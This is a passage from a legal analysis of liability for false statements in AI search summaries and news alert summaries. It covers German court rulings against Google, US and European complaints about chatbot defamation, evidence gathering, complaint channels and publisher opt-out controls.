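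The BBC has a stake in this finding, as it did in the test of the assistants, but the finding is still plausible. When an assistant attributes a false statement to the BBC, most readers cannot tell whether the mistake was in the article or arose in the summary. Apple's first summaries displayed the BBC's name more prominently than Apple's, so blaming the BBC was a reasonable mistake.

Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey of 2,000 people in the UK, found that 63 per cent look to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, but that people still hold media brands directly responsible. Ipsos asked about AI in media generally, including media companies' own use of it, and it is fair to hold a broadcaster responsible for its own AI tools. Still, the result suggests that adding the word "AI" to a news item will not by itself shift blame away from the brand.

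Surveys ask people about errors in general, but people may react differently to a particular error. Researchers could show people the same false alert with no label, with Apple's small icon or with the new caption, and ask who was at fault. That would show whether people blame the original sender less when the intermediary is named. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with Apple's alerts.

### Is it enough that readers can check?

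Companies that rewrite messages can argue that readers can protect themselves, though a court in Munich was not persuaded when Google made a similar argument about AI Overviews. Apple's summaries are optional and now carry a caption, and readers can usually open the full article with a tap. Google's overviews include links. Companies can also argue that people have always had to decide how far to trust a headline or a rumour, and that a warning lets them keep a useful tool while taking more care when the answer matters.

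The argument holds to some extent for a careful reader with an important question. A person deciding whether to take a medicine has good reason to open the linked page, and may be much more likely to do so than someone looking up an actor's age. Pew's 1 per cent is an average over all kinds of searches and may hide this difference. But Agnoli and colleagues found that some overviews for high-risk health questions have no links.

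In ordinary reading, few people open the pages an overview cites. If 10,000 people saw an overview with an unsupported claim and clicked its links at the rate Pew observed, about 100 would open a cited page, and some of those would choose one unrelated to the claim. The other 9,900 would have only the overview to rely on, unless they found the facts elsewhere.

People are also most likely to check when something looks wrong, and many rewriting errors look normal. A parent in Harwick who sees the alert "Dorrin Foods admits fault over school meal bills" has no reason to suspect that the company actually blamed a software fault and denied overcharging, or to check the *Courier*'s article.

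Apple offers summaries so that people can take in their alerts at a glance, but it also advises them to verify the information. Checking every summary means reading both the summary and the original, which takes longer than reading the original alone, so most people who use the feature to take in their alerts at a glance will not check.

Checking the article protects only the reader who does it. If the parent opens it, they learn the truth, but Dorrin Foods may still lose customers among the parents who did not. The company never chose to use the summaries and never saw Apple's red warning. The *Courier* is in the same position, because readers who blame it for a false alert may never open the article and see that its reporting was accurate.

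## How is an error traced to the intermediary and corrected?

The subject of a false summary often learns of it late, from a customer or relative who saw it. By then the text may be gone, since the wording of AI Overviews almost always changes from day to day. A complainant therefore has to prove what the intermediary displayed, show that the cited pages did not contain it, and find a channel that gets the company to act. A Munich publishing house did this in early 2026 and eventually had to ask a court for an injunction against Google.

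### Proving what appeared

Recent lawsuits against Google suggest what a complainant should save, ideally on the day the false text appears.

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact search, and whether autocomplete suggested it | A different search may produce different text |
| The date, time, place and device | Overviews change from day to day and may vary by region |
| The whole results page, including any warning | The two sides may later disagree about what the reader saw |
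| A copy of every cited page | The pages may change before anyone compares them |
| The names of other people who saw the text | In defamation law, someone other than the subject must have received the statement |
| Every complaint and every reply | They show what the company knew, and when |

James Keene, an American author and former FBI informant, sued Google over AI overviews that described him as serving a life sentence. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), he recorded the searches that produced them, such as "Jimmy Keene net worth", and alleges that relatives and friends saw two of the overviews. But his exhibits do not settle whether a warning appeared. Google says every overview carries one, while Keene says his lawyer's test searches showed none.

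The activist Robby Starbuck has a different gap in his evidence. He alleges that Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, but he has not named the two strangers who asked him about such claims. His lawyer acknowledged that this could become a problem. Starbuck also relies on an answer from Google's AI that 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about him. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, accepted this figure for now, because a Delaware judge must assume at this early stage that a claimant's allegations are true. The figure is weak evidence, because a chatbot may have no access to usage records and can invent numbers as well as accusations. Google's own logs would be far more reliable.

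The Munich publisher was better prepared. LG München I (2026), a judgment of the city's regional court, cites e-mails in which one man sent another a copy of each overview, and a printout of an entire first page of results. Google did not concede that the overviews had appeared. The court found the publisher's evidence credible, so it did not decide whether a company may plead ignorance of its own output. This evidence was enough for a preliminary injunction, which requires less than full proof.

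Screenshots alone are less convincing because anyone can edit an image. A message sent to someone else at the time at least establishes the date.

### Comparing the text with the cited pages

To find out who introduced an error, the complainant compares each statement with the pages the overview cites. In the Harwick example, if the report linked for the failed hygiene inspection names only Dorrin Farm Foods, the intermediary introduced the error. If the link leads to a forum post that accuses Dorrin Foods, the forum user made the error and the intermediary repeated it, so the company can complain to both.

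In the Munich case, the most damaging claim in the overviews was that the publisher was connected with other companies that had a poor reputation. Comparing the overviews with their sources showed that none of the linked pages made this connection. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher. The overviews also took from that warning an accusation about bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that never happened. The warning may have been correct about the business it described, in which case the law firm had nothing to correct.

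Other accusations were harder to trace. Google submitted customer reviews and forum posts that complained of unjustified payment reminders, missing deliveries and name changes, so parts of the overviews may well have reflected what people had written. The court answered that reviews by unknown users did not establish that the accusations were true and did not contain the overviews' wording.

The publisher asked for a ban on ten claims about itself and won on eight. It lost on the claim that it worked with a particular debt collector because the court did not consider this damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publisher had not denied it in its sworn statement. It lost on the other because neither overview contained that claim. The publisher had apparently described an impression the text gave instead of quoting the text.

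### The Munich publisher's complaint

The publisher has 12 imprints and sells their books and magazines through an online shop. Its subsidiary GeraMond, which specialises in technology and history, joined the case. The table follows the court's statement of facts, which gives the dates of the searches as the publisher reported them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 January | A search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (fraud scheme) produces an overview confirming that the business is known for dubious practices |
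| 26 January | Another search produces a differently worded overview with similar accusations |
| 2 February | The publisher's lawyers send Google a letter, with a copy by e-mail. Google replies that it cannot process complaints sent to that e-mail address and refers them to a web form. The lawyers then submit the complaint through the form |
| 10 February | A new search produces a text that is similar in its main points |
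| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| Date unknown, before the judgment | New overviews warn readers not to confuse the business with a dubious company that appears in similar contexts |
| 28 May | The court grants the injunction |

Readers could find these overviews without suspecting fraud. Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" when someone entered the company's name. A customer who only wanted to order a magazine could have accepted the suggestion out of curiosity and received an answer beginning with "Yes".

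Google took 22 days to ask its question. In court it argued that the complaint did not show an obvious violation, because Google could not know whether the publisher had ties to the other companies. It also objected that one of the overviews did not name the parent company and that the complaint did not explain why the remaining accusations were false.

Anyone could have opened the law firm's article and seen that it concerned someone else, without inside knowledge of the publisher. The court made the same observation, and noted that Google had not compared the overviews with their sources even after the complaints. Google is right that an outsider cannot easily check ties between companies, and some complainants do want to suppress true statements.

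The later overviews told the companies apart, as the publisher could reasonably have hoped. It is unclear whether the complaint led to this change, which Google attributed to a revision through machine learning.

### Where to complain

**Feedback buttons** are the quickest way to report an error. Anyone can press the thumbs-down button under an AI Overview, but they normally receive no decision and may later have no proof of what they reported. The button works for telling Google about a mistake in a recipe, but not for building a record of complaints about a false accusation.

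**Legal removal forms** produce such a record and are meant to reach staff who can remove or block an answer. Google's objections in Munich suggest including the exact text, the search, the cited pages, and an explanation of why each statement is false and why the complainant is affected. A reply may not end the problem. Keene alleges that he complained three times in 2025 and received an apology each time.

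**The Digital Services Act** requires hosting services in the EU to let people report illegal content electronically, to decide on reports carefully and to tell the sender the decision. The sender must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, such as a web address. An overview has no lasting address of its own. The procedure was also designed for content that a service stores for other people, and the Munich court held that an overview is not such content.

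A notice may therefore work better against a source. If a forum post falsely accuses Dorrin Foods of failing an inspection, a notice informs the forum's operator, who may lose the Act's protection by leaving the post online. A notice would have achieved nothing against the law firm's article in Munich. The Act still leaves people free to ask a national court for an injunction, as the publisher did.

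**Rectification under the GDPR**, the EU's data protection law, gives natural persons a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. Companies do not have this right, so LG München I did not apply the GDPR to the publisher. Dorrin Foods could not use it either, though its owner could if an overview made false statements about her.

People have found it difficult to get a chatbot's statements corrected. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, describes two complaints the group brought against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, concerned an incorrect date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it for certain prompts.

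The second complaint concerned a far more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but he did have three sons and the answer named his real home town. ChatGPT had apparently not searched the web, so there was no cited page to check the story against. Holmen had a permanent link to the conversation, which noyb (2025) included as evidence in the complaint to Norway's data protection authority. He had first complained to OpenAI, which sent him a standard reply.

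The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust its model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. By then ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story, which noyb attributes to a new version that searches the web when someone asks about a person. When Neowin asked the same question for *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer and acknowledged that it might be describing more than one man.

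noyb argues that this is not a full correction, because the false information may still be in the model, and the GDPR also applies to data that a company keeps to itself. Outsiders cannot check whether it is there, and lawyers disagree about whether a model stores personal data at all. For Holmen, the change that mattered most was that people who asked about him no longer read that he was a murderer. But OpenAI made that change for all its users, and nothing suggests that his complaint prompted it.

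### What publishers can do on their own pages

Publishers can limit what Google shows without waiting for a reply, by adding instructions to their pages. Google's *AI features and your website* lists four of these instructions. In June 2026, Google also began testing a separate setting for AI features.

| Control | What it does | Cost to the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| noindex | Removes the page from Google Search | All visitors from Google Search to that page |
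| nosnippet | Prevents Google from showing a snippet or using the page as a supporting link in AI features | The ordinary search result has no snippet either |
| max-snippet | Limits the length of the text | Ordinary snippets may be shorter too |
| data-nosnippet | Excludes marked passages | Ordinary snippets cannot use those passages |
| AI setting in Search Console, Google's service for site owners | Keeps the site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode | No visitors from those features |

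Publishers sometimes confuse these with Google-Extended, a control that keeps their content out of some of Google's other AI systems. Search Engine Journal says Google-Extended does not affect AI Overviews.

A publisher that uses nosnippet may lose more readers than it expects. If the *Harwick Courier* used it on the school meals article, a parent searching for Dorrin Foods would see only a headline, while competing newspapers' results would still include a line or two of text. Many parents would probably click on one of those instead. With data-nosnippet, the *Courier* could withhold only the sentence about overcharging. But if it accidentally withheld the company's denial, it would make a one-sided summary more likely.

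The new setting avoids the damage to ordinary search results. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promises not to use a site's choice to rank pages outside its AI features. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google began testing the setting with some British sites on 3 June 2026, the day the UK competition authority imposed its first binding conduct requirement on the company. According to the marketing agency Herdl, website owners elsewhere, including in the United States, have since noticed the setting.

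None of these controls makes a summary more faithful. If the *Courier* opts out, Google may answer the same question from the parents' forum. The *Courier*'s name would no longer appear beside a false statement, but readers might get a worse answer. Dorrin Foods has even less influence, because it cannot put instructions on the *Courier*'s pages or the forum's.

Publishers also have to guess when they need the controls. Google is introducing reports that show which of a site's pages appear in AI answers, how often and in which countries. The announcement does not list the wording of the answers among the data, so a publisher would know that Google had used an article but not whether the answer had misrepresented it.

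### Does a correction last?

Correcting the source works only if the source was wrong. Keene could not have solved his problem by editing Wikipedia, because the page Google cited did not contain the false statements. If the *Courier* had made a mistake and corrected it, Google would still have to revisit the page before its systems could use the new version. Google says several days to several months can pass between visits, though site owners can request an earlier one. Google could also keep finding the mistake on any other websites that had copied it.

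A correction tied to one search may fail when someone words the question differently. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's overviews on liver blood tests gave normal ranges without accounting for factors such as age and sex, so some patients could wrongly conclude that they were healthy. Google removed the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". But Android Authority reported that a search for "lft reference range", which uses the medical abbreviation, still produced an overview.

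Several hours after the story appeared, TechCrunch tried the reworded searches and found that they no longer produced overviews, according to TechBriefly (2026). Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* found that the two original searches still had none on the Tuesday after the Sunday report. Google may have extended the block to similar questions, or its system may have stopped producing overviews for them. Either way, Google had removed the answers rather than corrected them, and had done so under pressure from a national newspaper's investigation, which drew more attention than a complaint from Dorrin Foods would.

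Those checks covered a few searches over about two days. Nobody appears to have tracked a set of corrected overviews for months by repeating the original searches and trying reworded ones, so the best information on longer periods comes from people suing Google. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports on Keene's new complaint of October 2026. He had objected in June 2025 to an overview that described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, and he alleges that the same claim reappeared almost a year later, on 15 June 2026. In September, another overview allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, so this is closer to the truth than the life sentence, but he denies ever being a kingpin.

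Starbuck's allegations follow a similar pattern. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in his lawsuit date from after the second letter. One, that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, allegedly appeared on four days that August. But the judge did not have the letters, so it is unclear whether they warned Google about that claim or about others. Neither man has yet had to prove his account.

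In Munich, Google argued that the publisher no longer needed an injunction because the disputed overviews had stopped appearing. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims returned and, by its own account, could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. The injunction carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

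A fine gives Google a reason to look for the false claims itself instead of waiting for the next complaint. The publisher still has to watch for them, because a court will not impose the fine unless someone notices a new violation and saves the evidence before the text changes again.

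## Do European courts treat an AI summary as the operator's own statement?

Two German courts have held Google responsible for false statements its AI made about a company and about a doctor. A third court decided that AI answers were not Google's own content, but that case concerned perfume trade marks. All three are regional courts, and no appeal court appears to have ruled on the question as of early December 2026. The EU has no single defamation law, so courts in other member states need not follow the German ones, though all apply the same safe harbours under the Digital Services Act.

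### Germany's older rules for search engines

A German court can order someone to stop violating another person's rights even if they were not at fault. The order can target a direct infringer, whose own conduct causes the violation, or an indirect infringer, who willingly contributes to it. An online service that counts as an indirect infringer usually has to act only after it learns of a problem, so Google has good reason to argue that it is an indirect infringer.

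The Munich court had to address two older judgments about Google by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, and its ruling summarises both. The first, from 2013, concerned autocomplete, which suggests search terms as someone types. A company and its founder objected because Google suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" alongside his name. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was in principle responsible for these combinations, because its own program had formed them by processing other people's searches and was not merely passing on information. But the court treated the wrong as a failure to prevent a violation, and it required operators to do only what was reasonable to prevent one. Google therefore normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

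The 2018 judgment concerned ordinary search results. A couple wanted Google to stop listing forum pages that insulted them. The court reasoned that people need search engines to make sense of the mass of material online, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten the search engines' existence. A search engine's operator also has no relationship with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it cannot easily find out whether a statement is true. It therefore has to act only when a specific notice alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance.

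A search engine loses this protection if it adopts someone else's content as its own. It does so if a reasonable average user would think it had taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court of Justice told judges to be cautious about assuming that a search engine has done so.

### Why the Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own

The Munich publisher wanted to stop overviews that linked it to fraud. Google argued that the 2018 rule should apply because it was still only running a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information. LG München I disagreed and classed Google as a direct infringer.

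The court began with the form of the overviews. They opened with "Yes", summarised the accusations, listed the features of the supposed fraud and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages had this structure. The court reasoned that Google's AI had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words, rather than just showing links with short extracts. This is the court's broadest argument, because it would apply to almost any AI Overview, including one that represents its sources perfectly.

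The court gave more weight to claims that appeared in none of the sources, such as the publisher's supposed connection with disreputable companies and frequent switching between their names. It added that ordinary search results would hardly have included the law firm's warning about another business.

Google also objected that the statements were not its own. The court answered that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and that only Google could influence the algorithms. On this view, it does not matter that nobody at Google chose or read the sentences. A newspaper is likewise responsible for an article its owner has never seen, although an editor has usually read it.

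The court then considered whether the reasons for protecting search engines also applied to overviews. Google may be unable to investigate other people's websites, but it can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors. Xu and colleagues' audit suggests that software could do much of this comparison, since two people agreed with 98 of the 100 labels they checked. Checking every overview before anyone reads it would still take time and money.

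The court also did not consider overviews necessary for using the internet, because ordinary search results already let people find their way through the "flood of data". An overview evaluates the material by a method that users cannot see, and so steers them towards a particular answer. The court acknowledged that many people may find this convenient, but thought they could manage without it. Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports this point, because people whose overviews the researchers removed were just as satisfied with their searches.

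The court also distinguished the overview from autocomplete, because a suggested search term is part of a question, while an overview answers it. Someone who sees "fraud" in the search box may wonder whether the accusation has any basis, but people who read the overview were told that it did.

The last argument was about a gap in legal protection. The publisher could not sue the law firm, which had never accused it of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher might have nobody to sue over a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove. This is a convincing reason to drop the requirement that a violation be obvious, but a weaker one for holding Google liable before anyone complains, because a duty to investigate every specific complaint would close most of the gap.

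According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, a provider whose AI text is treated as its own statement is in principle liable as if it had written the text itself.

### "Users know they have to check"

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI text blindly. It said the links show them that the information comes from other websites, and that they can open those pages to check the overview against them. Google concluded that it was not taking responsibility for the content.

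LG München I accepted that users might be able to check the summary and might know that they should. But the person who made a statement does not normally escape liability because readers could disprove it through further research. German courts already apply this principle where people read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes a complete statement, the publisher may be liable for it even when the article inside corrects the impression. Courts have applied the same rule to teasers, the short texts that promote an article on a website or in an app.

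The court found that an overview, too, can be understood by itself. These overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check them. The court also said that a summary would lose much of its value if everyone had to read all the linked pages anyway. Pew's finding that people rarely clicked the links inside an AI summary supports the court's reasoning.

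Google could put a prominent warning above every overview. That would weaken the court's point about the missing hint, but not its point about usefulness. It would also do little to help the publisher if customers read the word "fraud" and ordered their magazines elsewhere.

Google also argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search. The court rejected this because Google gave no explanation or evidence. The argument may be stronger than Google made it seem, because an operator that faces a fine for repeating a false statement might withhold overviews about anyone who complains, including people whose critics are right.

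### Opinions without an author

LG München I treated some of the accusations as opinions rather than facts. These included the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices, because it mixed a factual claim about the publisher's reputation with a judgement about its conduct. German law protects even harsh and badly reasoned opinions, so the court had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation.

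The court accepted that Google, although a foreign company, could in principle rely on freedom of expression. But it gave this freedom little weight, because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's conviction, and because offering AI search was mainly a business activity. The opinion also rested on the false connection with other companies, which further reduced its protection.

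The court treats the overview as Google's own statement when it assigns liability, but hardly as Google's opinion when it considers free speech. These positions are compatible because a company can be responsible for what its product does without holding the opinions in the product's output. Google might still find this unfair, and the reasoning does leave AI-written opinions with less protection than a human reviewer would have for the same words. Readers may also have an interest in critical summaries, whether a person or an AI writes them.

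### When an overview matches its sources

Google may be liable even when an overview is faithful to its sources. LG München I emphasized comparing overviews with their sources, but it also prohibited accusations that might have come from the customer reviews Google had submitted.

These accusations could seriously damage the publisher's business, so Google had to show that they were true, and the reviews were not enough. Google had also adopted the accusations by using them to write its own statements.

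Suppose several people on a parents' forum write that Dorrin Foods sends bills twice. An overview that says "Dorrin Foods bills customers twice" may match its sources, but under the Munich reasoning Google would still have to show that the claim is true. Google would be in a better position if it wrote "Some forum users complain of being billed twice" and linked to their posts, though the court did not have to decide such a case. Complying with the judgment is harder than the court's remarks about comparing texts suggest, because Google also has to consider whether its sources are right.

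### What the judgment leaves open

LG München I decided that, after a notice, Google cannot limit itself to obvious violations. It left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. The court said that one might consider starting the duty only once Google is notified, but that this made no difference here because the publisher had complained.

The open question of when liability begins matters for harm that occurs before the operator is notified. If a school cancels its contract with Dorrin Foods on Monday because of a false overview and the company complains on Wednesday, a duty that begins with notice does not cover Monday's loss. The court classified Google as a direct infringer, which suggests earlier liability because a direct infringer is normally responsible for its own statement from the start. However, the court's remark about notice suggests that liability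 begins only once Google is notified.

The judgment does not settle whether Google owes compensation either. The publisher asked only for an injunction, which does not require fault, while damages for such a violation generally do. The court refused to apply the Digital Services Act's safe harbour, reasoning that Google was doing more than storing content for others. It also noted that even when the safe harbour applies, the Act lets national courts order a service to stop a violation. The safe harbour is therefore likely to matter more in a future claim for damages than it did in Munich.

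The EU's AI Act helped neither side. The court read the relevant provisions as letting people complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any claims they have under other laws.

In one of the two requests that the court refused, the publisher sought to ban the claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Readers could at most have inferred this claim from the overviews. German courts prohibit an implied statement only if it is a statement of fact and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. Otherwise, speakers would have to anticipate and reject every possible inference. People harmed by what an AI summary implies will therefore find it harder to win than people it openly accuses.

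The court rejected Google's attempt to limit the injunction to Germany, reasoning that EU rules provide for other member states to recognise its decisions.

All of this comes from a court of first instance in interim proceedings. Tech Times reported on 12 June 2026 that Google would appeal, but it is unclear whether it did. An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court and end there, because German law does not allow a further appeal on points of law in interim injunction proceedings. The Federal Court of Justice, which decided the 2013 and 2018 cases, could rule only if someone brought a full lawsuit.

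### Aachen applies the reasoning to AI Mode

On 24 September 2026, the regional court in Aachen followed Munich in an order about AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. It concerned a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until the end of June. In August, a colleague told him what AI Mode produced for a search that combined his name with "Freistellung" (release from duties). The answer described a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor.

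According to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches*, the answer also described criminal proceedings against the doctor for sexual coercion. He asked Google to delete the statements the day he learned of them. Google replied that it would take no action, and it did not change its position after a lawyer's letter in September. The court issued the injunction 27 days after the colleague's discovery, without hearing Google first.

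The court adopted the Munich court's view that AI search produces new statements by evaluating and combining other people's content. It had unusually good evidence that the statements in this case were false, because the doctor had provided a sworn statement and the judges themselves knew that the criminal case had been against someone else.

They also held that Google could easily have checked. They wrote that its own AI would have concluded the statements were false if Google had presented it with the doctor's objections. They may be right about the doctor's case. Zyskind's study of literature searches similarly found that models rejected most of their own wrong claims about cited papers when they checked those papers separately. But asking the AI is a poor general test, because a model may wrongly accept a confident complaint from someone who wants to hide a real conviction. Comparing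 the answer with court records or reliable reports would be safer.

The Aachen court did not resolve the question that the Munich court left open. Google had received two warnings, and both Pfitzer and Löffel Abrar treat its knowledge of the error as part of the reason it was liable. An order issued without hearing the other side is also a weaker precedent than a judgment after a hearing, because nobody has tested the claimant's arguments.

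Pfitzer mentions a comparable German decision about Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Companies may also be able to rely on competition law, which restricts how dominant firms treat other businesses, instead of showing that a false AI text damaged their reputation. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the regional court in Frankfurt regards false AI search texts as a possible impediment to competition under certain conditions. This route might help against an error that diverts customers without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, such as a false statement that Dorrin Foods no longer delivers to schools.

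### Berlin's answer in a trade mark case

Four days after the Munich judgment, the second regional court in Berlin took a very different view of the same product. A company in a perfume and cosmetics group objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode answers about "Duftzwillinge" (fragrance twins), cheaper perfumes that imitate the scent of famous ones. When users asked for a twin of one of the company's perfumes, Google listed several suppliers and linked to their websites. Advertisements for the original perfumes and for imitations sometimes appeared above the overview.

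The company argued that Google was using its trade marks to promote competitors. For such a claim, EU trade mark law requires the defendant to have active control over how the mark appears and to use it in its own commercial communication. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2010 that Google does not itself use a trade mark when it lets advertisers choose that mark as a keyword. It decided in 2022 that an online marketplace might itself use a mark when another seller offers the goods, if shoppers could think the marketplace was the seller.

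LG Berlin II (2026) found that Google met neither condition. On communication, the court reasoned that a normally informed and attentive user would see the AI text as a new format for search results. Links, extracts and preview images show that the material comes from elsewhere, and users do not expect Google to create its own content. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the text. The court also found that users would not think Google had a business connection with the perfumes, because they expect a search engine to include as much of the internet as possible.

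The court held that Google does not control what an answer contains, because that depends on what information other people have published and how well it fits the search according to patterns the AI has recognised. The company had not shown that Google favoured its advertisers when selecting sources. The advertisements above the overview made no difference either, since earning money from a service that displays trade marks does not amount to using them.

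The claim under unfair competition law also failed. The company sells perfume and Google runs a search engine, so the court did not consider them competitors. The makers of imitations paid Google nothing for the answers, and any extra sales they made were only a side effect.

### Can both courts be right?

| | Munich | Berlin | Aachen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | AI Overview | AI Overview and AI Mode | AI Mode |
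| Complaint | False accusations against a publisher | A perfume company's trade marks in lists of imitations | Another man's legal troubles attributed to a doctor |
| Law | A company's right to protect its reputation | Trade mark and unfair competition law | A person's right to protect their reputation |
| Did the answer match its sources? | Not in its most serious claims | Apparently yes | No, it merged two people |
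| Whose content was it? | Google's own | Other people's, in a new search format | New statements for which Google is responsible |
| Result | Mostly granted | Refused | Granted |

The outcomes are compatible. A company can publish a sentence about a perfume without using the perfume's trade mark to sell anything, just as a journalist can. The answers before LG Berlin II also summarised real comparisons on real websites, so the court had no invented accusation to attribute to anyone. Finally, the perfume company had told the court that its case was not about whether Google ignored a complaint, an important issue in the other two cases.

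Some of the courts' reasoning conflicts. The Munich court held Google responsible for the text because it controls the algorithms, while the Berlin court counted Google's lack of control over particular answers in its favour. Both descriptions of the technology are fair, because Google designs the system but does not select each sentence. They are relevant to different legal questions. A trade mark claim depends on whether Google used a particular mark for its own business. An injunction against a false statement does not require intention, so it is enough that Google runs the system that produced the statement and can stop it.

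The courts' views of what users believe are harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges wrote, in terms close to the Federal Court of Justice's 2018 test, that Google neither adopts the content nor visibly takes responsibility for it. The Munich judges regarded the same kind of text as a statement by Google. Neither judgment cites a survey or experiment on what users believe. Such evidence would be useful because, as Xu and colleagues note, many people may not realise that a machine wrote an overview.

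Even if the Berlin court is right about what users believe, that view does not help Google much when an overview adds something that is not in its sources. A reader who assumes that Google is summarising other websites will attribute the addition to one of them. In the Munich case, the false connection would have seemed to come from a law firm, which would have made it more credible.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that search engines have always organised information automatically, and that treating every generated answer as the operator's statement could encourage operators to suppress too much. It also cites an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which emphasises transparency and risk management and does not treat AI providers as having authored everything their models produce. This last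 argument is weak, because a code on transparency would not normally settle who is liable for defamation.

Grünecker's point about complaints is stronger. The duty to compare an overview with its sources after a notice may affect search companies more than the question of whose statement the overview is. A court could impose that duty and still agree with the Berlin court that users see overviews as search results. The Munich publisher and the Aachen doctor would probably have won under such a rule too, since both had complained and both errors were fairly easy to confirm.

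### When should the originator share the blame?

The law firm in the Munich case had written about a different business, so it could not reasonably be blamed for the overview. LG München I observed that a person cannot demand that website owners stop making a statement they never made. The same reasoning protects the *Harwick Courier* if an AI model turns its careful article into "Dorrin Foods Overcharged Schools".

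A snippet is harder to judge, because its words come from the originator. The Munich court contrasted overviews with links and short previews, so the 2018 rule probably still covers ordinary snippets. In the snippet "… the caterer Dorrin Foods overcharged three schools last year", every word is the *Courier*'s, but Google's software cut the opening words, "Council auditors are examining whether". Under the 2018 rule, Dorrin Foods would have to notify Google and show that the violation was obvious, which it could do by pointing to the missing words.

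The company might also be able to take action against the *Courier*. Germany's broad definition of an indirect infringer can include someone who willingly contributes to another's violation and has the legal means to prevent it. The *Courier* published the sentence and could have kept it out of snippets with an instruction in the page's code.

But that would not be enough to justify blaming the newspaper. Snippets change with the search, so an editor cannot know where Google will cut the text. Any report of an accusation contains words that sound like a finding when taken out of their sentence. The Munich court refused to make speakers anticipate every inference their readers might draw, and making writers anticipate every possible cut would be just as unreasonable.

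Originators deserve blame for errors in text they write to stand alone. Publishers write the title element and the meta description partly for people who see only a search result. If the *Courier*'s meta description said "Dorrin Foods overcharged schools" and Google copied it, the newspaper could not excuse itself by pointing to the careful article underneath. The German rule on front-page readers supports this, because under it courts judge a self-contained headline or teaser separately from the article. Someone who publishes a falsehood so that AI systems will repeat it is also responsible for it, even if the operator is liable.

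Some pages fall between these cases because they are accurate but easy to misread in extracts. Suppose a local directory lists "Dorrin Foods" directly above "Failed hygiene inspection: Dorrin Farm Foods", and a snippet runs the two lines together. People who open the page can see that the entries are separate, so the directory has done nothing wrong by publishing them. Once Dorrin Foods has explained the problem, however, it seems reasonable to expect the directory to put a blank line or another entry between the two firms, since the change takes a few minutes and removes no information.

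The *Courier* should not have to delete or hide its sentence about the auditors, because the sentence is true and parents have an interest in reading it. A small newspaper may be easier to pressure than Google, and a company under investigation could use complaints about snippets to get accurate reporting removed. Any duty on originators should therefore cover only changes that leave the information intact, and the intermediary should still have to correct its own extract.

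## How do courts in the United States and other common-law countries treat the question?

American courts have not settled who is responsible for a false AI summary. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025, partly because the one person who read the false text had good reason to doubt it. Two newer lawsuits against Google, one by a solar company in Minnesota and one by the activist Robby Starbuck, appear to be ongoing as of early December 2026. No court in these three cases has ruled on whether Section 230 protects text that an AI system writes. England, Australia and Canada have no equivalent of Section 230, so courts there first ask whether the search engine published the statement.

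### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*), which Congress passed in 1996, protects an online service only from being treated as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. State law governs defamation in the United States, and Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it.

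An online service can also be an information content provider. If a parent writes on a forum that Dorrin Foods cheats schools, Section 230 protects the forum's operator because the parent provided the accusation. But if the operator adds that the company bribes inspectors, the company can sue the operator over that accusation.

Cases are harder when a service shapes or changes what its users write. Courts then commonly ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. An influential version of this test comes from a 2008 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, about a website for finding flatmates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped to develop allegedly discriminatory content.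 But it protected the site from liability for what users wrote in an open comments box, because the site had only provided the space.

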